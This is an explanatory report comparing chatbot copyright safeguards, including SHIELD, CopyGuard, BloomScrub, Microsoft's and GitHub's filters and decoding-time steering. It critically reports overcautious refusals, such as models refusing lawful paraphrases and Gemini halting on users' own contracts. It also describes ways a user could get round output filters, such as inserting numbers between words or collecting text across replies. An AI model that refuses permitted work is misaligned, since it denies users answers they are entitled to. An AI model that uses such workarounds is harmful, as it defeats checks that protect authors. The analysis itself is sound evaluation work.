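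Most other measures compare a response with a single reference text, usually the real continuation of the article in the prompt. The longest common substring is the longest unbroken stretch of text that appears in both. (Zhang and colleagues call it a "subsequence", which can have gaps, but their figures are too low for a measure that allows gaps.) ROUGE scores measure how many words or word sequences the two texts share.

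Suppose an evaluator gives a model the opening of a new article about the closure of the bridge. The real article continues with diversions and bus times, but the model repeats the sentence about the cracked hangers, which it memorised from a report published a year earlier in another newspaper. The longest common substring between the model's answer and the real continuation might be "the bridge", at 10 characters, and the ROUGE score would also be low, so both measures would make the answer look original. A search of the whole corpus would find all 140 characters. If the model also gave nine answers with no long quotations, its long-quote rate would be 10% at a threshold of 50 or 100 characters and 0% at 150.

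Something similar seems to have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. After rewriting, no response to a *Times* article matched the real continuation for more than 54 characters in a row. But the search of the whole corpus found matching passages longer than 50 characters in about one response in nine. Most of these passages probably came from other articles or from other parts of the same article, including the opening given in the prompt. Some may be common newspaper phrases, so the figure does not mean that a ninth of the responses infringed copyright.

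The long-quote rate counts each response once, whether it copies 101 characters or a whole chapter. An evaluator should therefore calculate it at several thresholds and report the longest match. Mueller and colleagues' significant reproduction rate measures the amount of copying by adding up the lengths of all matches over 160 characters and dividing the total by the number of books.

### Which works to protect

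A filter can find copies only of works that it has indexed. Wei and colleagues imagine the index as a blocklist that copyright owners supply, much as owners now send takedown notices to websites. Owners know what they own, whereas a deployer may discover only after training that the data included a particular work. But the list doesn't protect authors who have never heard of it.

GitHub instead indexes every public repository on its site. Programmers don't have to ask for their code to be covered, but Copilot's filter also blocks code that its author has licensed for anyone to reuse. GitHub acknowledged in 2022 that blocking did not suit every case. Customers can now choose to see matching suggestions, and Copilot links to the matching files and names any licence it found. The index leaves out private repositories and code on other sites.

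The same limitation applies to Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, which covered 28,000 *Times* articles in one experiment and 10,000 CNN articles in the other. They used the same articles to build the filter and to calculate the long-quote rate, so the rate after declining was zero by design. Neither the filter nor the measurement would have detected copying from a *Washington Post* article. An evaluator can learn more by also checking the model's output for text from works that the filter does not index.

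Copyright expires at different times in different countries. In the EU it generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Mueller and colleagues therefore treated books by authors who had died before 1954 as free to copy in their tests in early 2024. By December 2026 the cut-off is 1956. A. A. Milne died in January 1956, so the text of *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926) remains in copyright in the EU until the end of 2026. In the United States it has been free to copy since 2022, because American copyright in books of that period lasts 95 years from publication. A chatbot with a single worldwide list of protected books must either refuse Americans a text they may lawfully copy or give Europeans one that is still protected.

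The list also has to identify particular texts, not just titles. Anyone may copy Homer's Greek, but a recent English translation of the *Odyssey* is probably in copyright.

### Keeping the list up to date

Licences also change the list. A deployer that licenses a publisher's articles can take them off the list, but has to put them back if the licence ends. With a filter, the deployer only has to change the index, whereas unlearning a newly listed work would require another round of training. Zhang and colleagues present easy updating as an advantage of their method, but their index is a Bloom filter, which does not normally allow single entries to be deleted. To remove a work, the deployer would have to rebuild the index or keep a separate one for each publisher.

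GitHub refreshes its index every few months, so the filter misses newer code and may still match code that its owner has deleted. A news filter needs more frequent updates, but when a search tool has fetched a new article, the system can compare the answer with it directly.

A deployer that accepts requests from copyright owners also has to check them. The German government told the Bundestag that platforms had often blocked public-domain and freely licensed works because of unjustified claims. Under the act, a platform must temporarily exclude people who repeatedly make such claims, and must do its best not to block the same works again. The act does not cover chatbots, but a chatbot's operator could adopt both rules if it kept a record of rejected claims.

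## Declining on the request: trained refusals, instructions and status checks

A chatbot can decide whether to decline a request before the model has written anything. This saves the compute that would go into generating a long passage and then withholding it, but the system has to predict what the answer would contain.

When a request arrives, the model has the user's words, any text the user has pasted in, and what it learned in training. A trained refusal relies on these alone. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them, until it declines similar ones without being told. A company can also put a refusal rule in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A status check looks up whether the requested work is still in copyright.

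### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook, requires the company's models to respect creators' intellectual property while trying to help the user. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still in copyright. The model should reply that it can't provide the full lyrics and offer to analyse the song's themes. In another, a user links to a 2020 news article about COVID and asks to see it. The model should decline to bypass the paywall and ask what information the user needs. OpenAI sets no maximum length for a quotation, and refusing the "full" lyrics seems to allow quoting a line or two. OpenAI revised the rulebook in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* do not list creators' rights among the changes.

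Anthropic's published rule is stricter. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the main instructions that the model received in Anthropic's own apps at the start of September 2026. Claude must not reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles "in whole or in part", not even a chorus or the last lines. Once Claude has refused, it should keep refusing narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyse the work instead.

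Read literally, this sets the threshold at zero characters, so Claude could not quote even one line of a song while explaining it, even though such a quotation is probably fair use in the United States.

Anthropic makes an exception for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Claude should rely on its own knowledge of the date, whatever the user says, and decline if it is unsure. The cut-off was already out of date when Anthropic published it, because the 95-year American copyright term had expired for poems from 1929 and 1930 by January 2026. The exception also covers some poems that are still in copyright in Europe. T. S. Eliot published *The Waste Land* in 1922 but died in 1965, so the poem stays in copyright in Germany until the end of 2035. Because the exception mentions only lyrics and poems, a literal reading would also stop Claude from reciting prose that is out of copyright,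 such as the first page of *Frankenstein*.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared this version of the prompt with the previous one and found that the ban on lyrics was new. Anthropic added it within days of the news that Sony Music and Warner Chappell were suing over lyrics, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence.

The published text is also incomplete. Willison asked Claude about it and got a description of further blocks of instructions, including some on web search and citation. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* reports that a leaked prompt for the earlier Fable 5 limited quotations to fewer than 15 words per source, or roughly 85 characters. A second-hand account of a leak is weak evidence, and the limit may have changed since. The rules for Anthropic's apps also may not apply to products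 that other companies build on Claude.

Neither developer reports in these documents how often its models follow the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rulebook as setting out how the company wants its models to behave.

### Why an instruction is a weak safeguard

Zhang and colleagues tested a system prompt as the only safeguard. They took it from DBRX, a language model released by the software company Databricks, because Wei and colleagues had tested the prompts in common use and found it the most effective.

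The instruction made no difference to the worst case on *New York Times* articles, where the longest passage that matched the real continuation was 542 characters with or without it. On CNN articles, the longest match rose from 314 characters without the instruction to 575 with it. That doesn't prove that the instruction encouraged copying, because the figure comes from a single response among many, and a small change in the prompt can change whether a model reproduces a memorised passage.

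The instruction did help a little on average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often each method beat another on a randomly chosen article and measure of copying. The instruction raised this win rate from about 27% to 33% in both experiments, while relevance fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 points out of 5. These averages don't reveal the 575-character passage, so a deployer that looked only at them might overrate the instruction as a safeguard.

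The instruction failed partly because it gave the model nothing to compare its output with. To follow a rule against reproducing news articles, the model has to detect when the sentence it is generating comes from one. But it generates a memorised sentence the same way as any other, by choosing one likely token after another. The requests in this experiment also looked harmless, since nobody asked for a copy.

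The experiment tested the instruction under unfavorable conditions. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and its extra training on the test articles may also have made it worse at following instructions. A larger and newer model may well do better, but its deployer would still need to measure the longest copied passage, because a system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### How SHIELD checks a work's status

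A general instruction leaves the model to work out which texts are in copyright. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a safeguard that looks up each text's copyright status and warns the model only when a text is protected.

SHIELD starts with a detector, which searches the request for works in a database. For each work c, the detector has an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. The probability that it assigns to a text T is

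P(T | c) = ∏ᵢ P_c(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁, …, wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁)

where wᵢ is the i-th token of T and P_c reflects only the word sequences in work c. If a long enough stretch of the request has a probability above a threshold θ, the detector flags the work. In the experiments n was 10, θ was 0.5, and the detector needed five hits in a row. Since a sequence of ten tokens rarely occurs twice in a book with different endings, this comes close to searching for an exact copy of about 14 tokens, or ten words.

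A user who asks for the first 100 words of a novel has not typed any of its text, so the detector also looks for titles and authors.

SHIELD then checks whether the flagged work is in copyright. It first searches Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain e-books, and treats any work it finds there as free to copy. If the work is not there, SHIELD sends its title and author to Perplexity, a search service built on language models, and stores the reply for later requests. Liu, Sun and colleagues chose a web search because they knew of no public database that gives the copyright status of every text. The US Copyright Office's catalogue, for instance, records registrations but does not clearly separate original works from later editions.

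The question to Perplexity doesn't mention the user's country, so a single answer for *Winnie-the-Pooh* would be wrong in either the United States or Germany during 2026. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest providers could vary access by location, as Netflix does with its catalogue. The question doesn't identify a translation or edition either, and a stored answer can go out of date.

If SHIELD finds no protected work, it passes the request to the model unchanged. Otherwise it adds a few sample requests and replies, which are all about *Harry Potter* whichever work it found. These show the model that it should refuse to recite a protected text and warn the user, but still summarise the book or name its author. The model makes the final decision, so SHIELD is essentially an instruction added only when a lookup finds a protected work.

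That lookup has to be accurate, because models tend to follow the warning even when it is false. In a test that attached the warning to every request for a set of public-domain books, Llama 3 refused 96% of the requests and Mistral refused all of them.

Checking the request first can make the system faster. For protected books, SHIELD cut Llama 3's average response time to 43% of normal, because a refusal is much shorter than a page of a novel. When SHIELD also checked a draft answer, the average rose to 157% of normal, because the model often had to write twice.

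### How far SHIELD raised refusals

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested SHIELD on 50 best-selling books that are in copyright in most countries. They used two prompts for each book. One was a direct request that named the title and author and asked for the first 100 words. The other gave only the book's first 50 words, which the model could continue if it had memorised the text. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are historical. The table averages refusals over both prompts and gives the longest run of copied words under either.

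| Model | Refusals without SHIELD | Refusals with SHIELD | Longest copy without SHIELD | Longest copy with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 100% | 33 words | 8 words |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 100% | 119 words | 6 words |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 92% | 65 words | 3 words |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 95% | 98 words | 3 words |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 100% | 19 words | 5 words |

GPT-4o's 49% refusal rate combines two very different results. Without SHIELD, it refused 98% of the direct requests and none of the prompts that gave an opening passage. Its training had taught it to recognise a request for a book but not a pasted opening. GPT-3.5 Turbo was similarly uneven, refusing 95% of direct requests for popular song lyrics but only 18% of those for best-sellers. Users can also deliberately get round trained refusals.

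SHIELD had an advantage in this test because its database contained the same texts that the researchers asked for. They kept only the first 1,000 words of each work, so the detector would probably miss a paragraph from the middle of a listed novel if a user pasted it without naming the book. It would also miss any book not in the database.

The refusal rates are also inexact, because Liu, Sun and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I apologize" or "I cannot provide". This method misses refusals worded differently, such as one that sends the user to a bookshop. It can also count responses that aren't refusals. The list included "Here is a summary of", so a useful summary counted as a refusal. So did a model's statement that it did not have the information, which may have been true. The fall in the longest copied passage is better evidence that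 SHIELD worked, since it does not depend on how the model phrased its reply.

### When the user supplies the text

A user can also paste in a protected text, or upload a photograph of one, and ask the model to repeat or translate it. OpenAI tells its models to assume that the user has the right to provide the text, partly because its terms of use forbid infringement. It says the model will often lack the context to judge, and relies on other measures to deal with misuse, such as monitoring, blocking particular requests and responding to reports. Anthropic is stricter, and its ban on lyrics covers even lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. This prevents people from assembling a famous song piece by piece, but a songwriter with an unpublished song cannot prove that they wrote it.

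Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, take the more suspicious view. They gave 12 models pictures of book excerpts, news articles, lyrics and software documentation, and asked the models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text. When the picture had no copyright notice, GPT-4o refused 91% of the requests to repeat the text but only 8% of those to paraphrase it. Claude 3.7 refused 22% and 2% respectively, and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none. Adding the original copyright notice as text raised Claude's average refusal rate across the four tasks from 7% to 28%, but Gemini's only from 1% to 4%.

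Their safeguard, CopyGuard, resembles SHIELD but needs no list of works. It reads the text in the picture and looks for a copyright notice. If it finds none, it searches the web for the source and uses a search-connected model to check whether the source is still in copyright. A separate component checks whether the user wants to redistribute the text and suggests a safer request, such as a summary. CopyGuard then warns the model if it finds both a protected text and a risky request.

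With CopyGuard, all the commercial models refused every request to repeat a text. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify refusals, and it agreed with human judges in 99% of 300 sampled cases, so these refusal counts are more trustworthy than SHIELD's. Refusals to paraphrase also rose, from 8% to 37% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 97% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small open model. Xu and colleagues count this as better compliance because they treat paraphrase as potentially infringing. But many paraphrases are lawful, so some of these refusals may have denied users a legitimate answer.

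Xu and colleagues report that models trained further to be more aware of copyright still could not judge whether a particular text was in copyright, and often refused any material they encountered. A model's weights do not reflect changes made after its training ended, whereas a status check can account for a licence granted or a copyright that expired yesterday.

### When the request is misleading

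A request can look risky even though the answer would copy very little. Mistral is the clearest example in the SHIELD tests. Without the safeguard, it refused only 1% of requests for best-sellers but never copied more than 19 words in a row. Liu, Sun and colleagues think it had probably not memorised the books. SHIELD raised its refusal rate to 100%. This prevented hardly any long copies, but it may have spared users some invented text, since a model that has not memorised a novel's opening can only make one up.

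The opposite error occurs when an ordinary request leads to a long copy. GPT-4o refused none of the 50 opening passages and continued one with 119 words from the book, but its longest copied run averaged only about nine words. Refusing every prompt of this kind would have prevented the long copy, but also many continuations that copied almost nothing. Nothing in the prompts shows which ones the model would complete from memory.

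Status checks have the same difficulty when the request doesn't identify a work. Suppose a user asks why the local bridge has closed. The question contains no title, author or copied words, so SHIELD would let it through. The model could still answer with a sentence it had memorised from a newspaper, or copy three paragraphs from an article its search tool had fetched. The system has to check the model's output to catch this.

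## Checking the answer: detect, rewrite, and decline if rewriting fails

A system that checks the finished answer does not have to predict what the model will write, and it can repair a bad answer instead of withholding it. Zhang and colleagues' safeguard, BloomScrub, works this way. It finds passages in the model's draft that match the protected corpus, has a second model reword them, and checks the new version. It declines only if several rounds of rewriting fail.

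Suppose a reader asks why the local bridge has closed, and the model's draft answer repeats a newspaper's sentence about the cracked hangers. BloomScrub would find the sentence, have it reworded, and probably send the reader an answer with the same facts. BloomScrub needs only the text of the draft, not the model's weights or word probabilities, so a company can use it with a model that runs on another company's servers.

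### The index

BloomScrub indexes every 25-character string in the protected corpus, moving through each article one character at a time (characters 1 to 25, then 2 to 26, and so on). It adds the strings to a Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, the program calculates its positions in the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the string was never added. If they are all 1, the string was probably added, though other strings may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter can therefore produce false hits, but it never misses a string that was added.

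For a filter with m bits, h hash functions and u different strings, the probability of a false hit is roughly

p ≈ (1 − e^(−hu/m))^h

The term e^(−hu/m) is the approximate share of bits that are still 0. The expression in brackets is therefore the share that are 1, and a false hit requires all h positions to land on a 1. The best number of hash functions is h = (m/u) × ln 2, which leaves about half the bits at 0. The space needed for each string is then

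m/u = −ln p / (ln 2)²

For an error rate of 0.1%, this gives 6.91 / 0.48, or about 14.4 bits per string, with ten hash functions.

If the 28,000 *New York Times* articles in the experiment average 6,000 characters, they contain about 168 million characters and almost as many 25-character strings. The filter would take up about 300 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory but is more than the 168 megabytes the articles themselves would take up at one byte per character.

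That is surprising, because Bloom filters are supposed to save space. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) describes the software that BloomScrub uses and reports an index only about 3% of the size of the original text. The index is small because it stores only non-overlapping blocks of 50 characters from each document. This works well for checking whether a training collection contains a particular document, but it can miss short quotations. With 25-character blocks, a copied passage of 73 characters might contain only one complete block, because it could start just after the beginning of one block and stop just before the end of another. A system with a threshold of 50 characters would let it through. Indexing every string, including overlapping ones, avoids this problem but gives up the saving in space.

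An exact index, such as a suffix array, might therefore suit a small corpus better. A suffix array sorts every position in a text by the characters that follow it. It produces no false hits and shows where each match comes from. In Marone and Van Durme's comparison, a suffix array took up 1.9 times as much space as the text, close to the 1.8 times estimated above. Zhang and colleagues mention suffix arrays as a possible replacement but did not try them.

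A Bloom filter stores no readable text, so a publisher might prefer to give a deployer a filter instead of its articles. Marone and Van Durme warn that this offers little protection if the filter contains every string. Someone who knows 25 characters of an article can try each possible next character, see which one produces a hit, and rebuild the article one character at a time. The publisher should therefore treat such a filter as confidential.

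### Detection and rewriting

BloomScrub looks up every 25-character string in the draft. When k consecutive strings produce hits, it joins them into one quote of k + 24 characters. The sentence about the bridge has 140 characters, so it contains 116 overlapping strings. If all of them produce hits, the quote has 116 + 24 = 140 characters, which is the whole sentence.

If the longest quote has at least τ characters, BloomScrub has the rewriting model paraphrase the draft with different words and sentence structures while keeping its meaning. The prompt also includes the longest quote, with an instruction to rewrite it completely. BloomScrub then searches the new version for quotes. Zhang and colleagues allow at most five rewrites. If a quote of τ characters or more remains after the last one, the user gets the refusal.

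The rewriting model does not receive the user's request, so it cannot check whether the new version still answers the question. Each round also paraphrases the previous round's output, so small errors can accumulate. A draft with three long quotes may need three rounds because the instruction names only one quote at a time. However, each round paraphrases the whole text, which may remove the other quotes sooner.

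The experiments used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same output for the same input. If the rewriting model returned a text unchanged, every later round would too. A deployer could avoid this by adding randomness to the rewriting model's choice of words.

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. BloomScrub has to hold the answer back until it passes the check, so users wait longer for the first word even when there is nothing to rewrite.

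### Why long indexed passages cannot get through

Zhang and colleagues call BloomScrub "certified" because its construction guarantees that it never releases an indexed passage longer than τ. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an answer contains a passage of L characters from an indexed work, and L is at least 25. The filter contains every 25-character string in that passage, and there are L − 24 of them.
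2. A Bloom filter never misses a string that it contains, so all L − 24 lookups produce hits, one after another.
3. BloomScrub joins these hits into a quote of at least 25 + (L − 24) − 1 = L characters. Neighbouring hits can make the detected quote longer than the real passage, but nothing can make it shorter.
4. BloomScrub releases an answer only if its longest detected quote is shorter than τ. Any copied passage in the answer must therefore be shorter than τ too.

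The threshold has to be at least 25 for this to work. The program must also standardise spaces, punctuation and capital letters in the same way for the index and the answer. The lengths in the proof are measured after that step.

The proof holds even if the rewriting model is poor. A poor model causes more refusals but cannot let a long passage through. However, the guarantee requires the refusal step, which Zhang and colleagues describe as optional. Without it, the system releases the last rewrite even if it still contains a long quote.

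### Refusals that the design could avoid

False hits can make a quote look longer than it is, but they should cause very few refusals. An answer of 900 characters contains 876 overlapping 25-character strings, so an error rate of 0.1% produces about one false hit per answer on average. An isolated false hit looks like a quote of only 25 characters and matters only next to a real match. With a threshold of 50 characters, a real match of 49 would reach the limit if the string on either side produced a false hit. The probability of this is about 1 in 500, and for a match of 48 characters it is about three in a million.

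Common phrases are probably a bigger problem. BloomScrub checks whether each string occurs somewhere in the corpus, but not whether neighbouring strings come from the same article. Suppose one article contains "the council said in a statement on Thursday" and another contains "said in a statement on Thursday that the bridge". If an answer includes "the council said in a statement on Thursday that the bridge", BloomScrub detects a quote of 59 characters, although neither article contains more than 47 of them in a row. Zhang and colleagues consider this joining useful because it catches text stitched together from several copied pieces, but it also catches ordinary newspaper language. Marone and Van Durme found that 7.5% of the 25-character strings in a large sample of web text, books and other documents also occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 1.6% of 50-character strings.

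A second filter that stores every string of τ characters in the corpus could resolve most of these cases. Zhang and colleagues already use such a filter to calculate the long-quote rate. In the example, it would almost certainly show that none of the answer's 50-character strings occurs in the corpus, so the system could release the answer. The guarantee would still hold because this filter, like the first, would not miss a 50-character passage that is in the corpus.

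The published algorithm also has a flaw in its last round. Its counter starts at 0 and the loop continues while the counter is at most 5, so a difficult answer goes through six rewrites, not five. BloomScrub checks the draft and the first five rewrites, but not the sixth. It declines because of the quotes it found in the fifth, so the user would get a refusal even if the sixth rewrite removed every long quote.

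If five rewrites is the intended maximum, the sixth only wastes computing time. But if a program stops the loop one round earlier to avoid this, it never checks the fifth rewrite, and some users will get refusals instead of acceptable answers. Searching for quotes once more before declining fixes this and takes far less time than another rewrite. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who plans to use it should check how it handles this step.

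Some quotes also survive because they are long official names, which the rewriting model cannot easily put another way.

### Tests on news articles

For each newspaper corpus, Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the articles for three passes, then had it continue each article from its opening. The rewriting model was also Llama 3.1 8B, but without the extra training, so it was less likely to restore the memorised wording. A deployer that uses the same model to generate and rewrite text may get worse results.

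The figures below are historical, since they are for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. They show what rewriting achieved with a 50-character threshold and refusal switched off.

| Measure | *Times*, no safeguard | *Times*, rewritten | CNN, no safeguard | CNN, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest match with the real continuation, in characters | 542 | 54 | 314 | 50 |
| Long-quote rate at 50 characters | 62.5% | 10.9% | 58.3% | 5.6% |
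| Long-quote rate at 100 characters | 20.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| Relevance score | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Faithfulness score | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Hallucination score (higher is better) | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Score on factual questions (F1) | 47.9% | 47.8% | 27.7% | 27.7% |

Rewriting removed almost every copied passage longer than 100 characters before the system declined anything. It also made the answers slightly worse, with the largest drop in the hallucination score on CNN articles, which fits the muddled percentages in the rewritten Gardasil story.

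The scores on factual questions barely changed with BloomScrub, but the test could hardly have detected any damage. F1 measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, and the correct answers to the *Times* questions have at most two or three words. BloomScrub has nothing to rewrite in a reply that short. Zhang and colleagues take the scores as evidence that BloomScrub preserves knowledge. The scores do show that it leaves short factual answers alone, which is useful, but not that facts in longer answers survive rewriting.

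BloomScrub did less well on average copying than on the worst cases. Its win rate against the other methods was 55.7% on the *Times* articles, the highest of any method, and 52.7% on CNN, where a method that changes the model's choice of words scored 65.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BloomScrub did better on the *Times* because it had a larger index. That may be right, but the articles and the trained models also differed.

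A lower threshold requires more rewriting. Zhang and colleagues tried six thresholds from 250 down to 50 characters on the *Times* articles, and the average number of rewrites rose to roughly two per answer. The rewriting model produces the whole answer again each time, so two rewrites roughly triple the amount of text generated. Ordinary use should require much less extra computation, because most drafts contain no long quotes and need only the check.

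Rewriting also reduced long quotes when the model was told only to paraphrase, not which quote to remove. On *Times* articles, this general instruction lowered the long-quote rate at 50 characters from 62.5% to 16.8%, nearly nine tenths of the reduction achieved by naming the quote, which lowered the rate to 10.9%. On CNN articles, the rate was 12.1% with the general instruction and 5.6% with the quote named. Relevance was the same with either instruction. Because the system would have to decline answers that still contained a long quote, the general instruction would lead it to decline about 50% more answers for the *Times* and more than twice as many for CNN.

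### Copying that the guarantee does not cover

Like other exact matchers, BloomScrub can miss copies with small changes. Changing three of the 24 words in the sentence about the bridge can bring its longest match below 50 characters. In the CNN experiment, the worst rewritten response still shared 84 of roughly 150 words with the real continuation, counted across all shared sequences. Declining did not lower that figure.

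Copying can also be non-literal, when a new text takes an author's plot, characters or arrangement of material but not the exact words. A German translation of an English novel would share almost no 25-character strings with the original, yet translating a protected novel normally requires permission. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable guarantee against non-literal copying. They cite a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues that measures both literal and non-literal copying in fiction.

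BloomScrub may turn literal copying into non-literal copying. It prompts the rewriting model to preserve the draft's meaning, so a rewritten page of a novel would probably keep the same events in the same order. The page would no longer contain long quotes, but the novelist might still have a good copyright claim. Rewriting a news report this way is much safer, because most of what the rewrite keeps is fact.

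A filter of this kind doesn't protect works and editions outside its index. A user could also get around it by asking the model to insert a number after every word, which would break up the matches but leave the text easy to read.

BloomScrub also checks each reply separately. At a threshold of 50 characters, a user could in principle collect a 600-character paragraph in 13 replies, each containing no more than 49 characters of it. The system could check all the replies in a conversation together, but the user could get around this by starting a new conversation. Google Books had a better defence against this kind of collection, because it permanently withheld some snippets and whole pages, however often people searched.

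### Filters that companies already use

Microsoft sells a filter called protected material detection as part of its Azure AI Content Safety service. The filter allows up to 11 words of a song's lyrics, 200 characters of a news article, and 40 characters of creative material in a recipe, such as a personal anecdote or an unusual name for a dish. It allows ingredient lists and basic cooking instructions of any length, which is consistent with the principle that copyright does not protect facts.

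These limits address a weakness of BloomScrub, which applies a single threshold to songs and news articles alike. They are also looser for news. Microsoft's rules would allow the sentence about the bridge, for example, while BloomScrub would rewrite it at a threshold of 50 or 100 characters.

Microsoft's rules also cover news text that is "substantially similar" to more than 200 characters of an article. If the filter applies this rule well, it should catch some of the lightly edited copies that BloomScrub misses. But Microsoft's guide gives no error rates and does not explain how the filter measures similarity, so customers need to test it on their own material.

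The filter has narrow coverage in some areas. Its web content category includes only the health site WebMD. Its index of computer code stops at 6 April 2023, so it cannot detect code published on GitHub since then.

Microsoft's filter flags a match and leaves the customer to block or revise the text. For code, it also returns the licence and the addresses of the matching files, according to Microsoft's instructions for developers. A deployer could combine this filter with a rewriting model to build a loop like BloomScrub's, but the loop would lack BloomScrub's guarantee because Microsoft does not promise that the filter finds every long match.

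If customers let GitHub's Copilot show matching code, where the reference to its source appears depends on how they use Copilot. Copilot Chat links to the matching code at the end of its response, and the Copilot cloud agent records matches in its session log. In a code editor, GitHub creates a reference only after the programmer accepts a suggestion, and it does not check suggestions the programmer has changed. Some Copilot products cannot block matches, according to GitHub's instructions for finding matching code.

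When GitHub made references generally available, it extended its indemnity, with conditions, to businesses that use them instead of blocking. References are a sensible alternative for code because many public licences allow reuse if the programmer credits the author or follows other terms. They would help less when a chatbot prints a chapter of a novel, because naming the novelist does not give permission to copy it.

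Google's Gemini can stop partway through an answer when it recites copyrighted material from its training data. Google's programming interface gives the reason for stopping as "RECITATION" and may return citation information for the recited passages. Stopping prevents the rest of the passage from appearing, but it can leave the user with an unfinished answer.

Some developers complain that this happens with documents they are entitled to use. *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a legal assistant built on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Users upload their own contracts, leases and court reports, and the developer says Gemini repeatedly stops while summarising or analysing them. In another forum post, *Encountering the finishReason*, a user reports the same problem when extracting text from documents. The user had permission to copy them and said so in the prompt,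 but Gemini still stopped. For some documents, it supplied a link to a copy on the web.

Two complaints are too few to tell how often Gemini makes this mistake, but the links suggest a likely cause. A matching filter can detect that a text appears elsewhere, but not whether the user has a right to it. Leases and contracts also contain standard clauses that appear on many websites. BloomScrub would have the same problem if its index contained those clauses, and it might reword a contract term whose exact wording matters.

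A deployer could reduce this problem by exempting passages that also appear in a document the user uploaded, since the user already has that text. The exemption should not cover articles the system's search tool fetched, because the user may never have had access to them.

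## Steering the wording instead of declining

A system can also reduce copying while the model is still writing. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities before it picks the next token. Steering methods change the scores or probabilities to make the model less likely to continue a protected passage. The user always gets an answer and can read it as the model writes it. But steering can make many answers slightly worse, whereas declining affects only some.

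### Blocking the next token

MemFree, which Ippolito and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps a list of every n-gram (a run of n tokens) in the protected works. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a listed n-gram. If so, it tries the next most likely token, and continues until it finds one that doesn't complete a listed n-gram.

If each word is one token and n is 6, the model can write the first five words of the newspaper's sentence about the cracked bridge hangers, "Engineers who inspected the bridge", but not the sixth, "in". If it writes "during" instead, it can copy the next five words before MemFree blocks another one. Over the whole sentence, MemFree would block only "in", "of", "warned" and "them". The other 20 words could stay, so most readers would still recognise the sentence.

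The replacements can also damage the answer. If a blocked word is a number or a name, the model has to write a different one, which may be wrong. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a sentence about a storm near Bermuda came out with an extra space and "forecast" in place of "forecasted", but was otherwise much the same. (That change happens to be good English.)

In their experiment, MemFree with n set to 6 reduced the longest match with the real continuation from 542 to 73 characters on *New York Times* articles, and from 314 to 164 on CNN articles. Six tokens are usually fewer than 30 characters long, so a match of 164 should be impossible. One likely explanation is that a model can often build the same word from different tokens, such as "fore" and "cast" instead of "forecast", so copied text can get past a check against a list of token sequences.

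### Weighing down a protected passage

R-CAD, short for reversed context-aware decoding, looks up a protected passage related to the prompt and runs the model twice, once with the passage in its context and once without. It then lowers the score of any token that the passage made more likely:

P(yᵢ) = softmax[(1 + α) × logit(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) − α × logit(yᵢ | c, x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here x is the prompt, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer so far, c is the protected passage, and α is the strength of the adjustment. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. The made-up scores below show what can happen when the model is about to write "hangers" in the sentence about the bridge.

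| Next token | Score without the passage | Score with the passage | R-CAD score, α = 1 | R-CAD score, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hangers | 5 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| cables | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| a meaningless fragment | −2 | −12 | 8 | 28 |

R-CAD pushes "hangers" below "cables", which avoids the newspaper's word but gets the fact wrong. It also gives the fragment the highest score, because the passage made it much less likely and R-CAD raises scores for that. This may be why R-CAD produced text such as "windsstrengthened" and "minsutasfrom" in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

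Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 in their main experiment. When they raised it to 3, the relevance score fell from 2.6 to 2.1. Faithfulness and freedom from hallucination also got worse, although the paper seems to swap the starting values of those two scores. The researchers say a higher α can reduce copying further but don't report by how much, so it's unclear how much less copying accompanied the drop in relevance.

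Declining compares well with R-CAD on the same *Times* articles. BloomScrub also scored 2.6 for relevance when it declined the answers it could not fix. Its longest match with the real continuation was 41 characters, compared with 291 for R-CAD at its normal strength. On CNN articles, BloomScrub with refusals scored 3.1 for relevance and R-CAD scored 2.7.

R-CAD also needs the text of the protected works, since it puts passages from them into the model's context. It doesn't help when a search tool has already put the article there, because both runs then contain the same text and their scores hardly differ.

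### An early comparison

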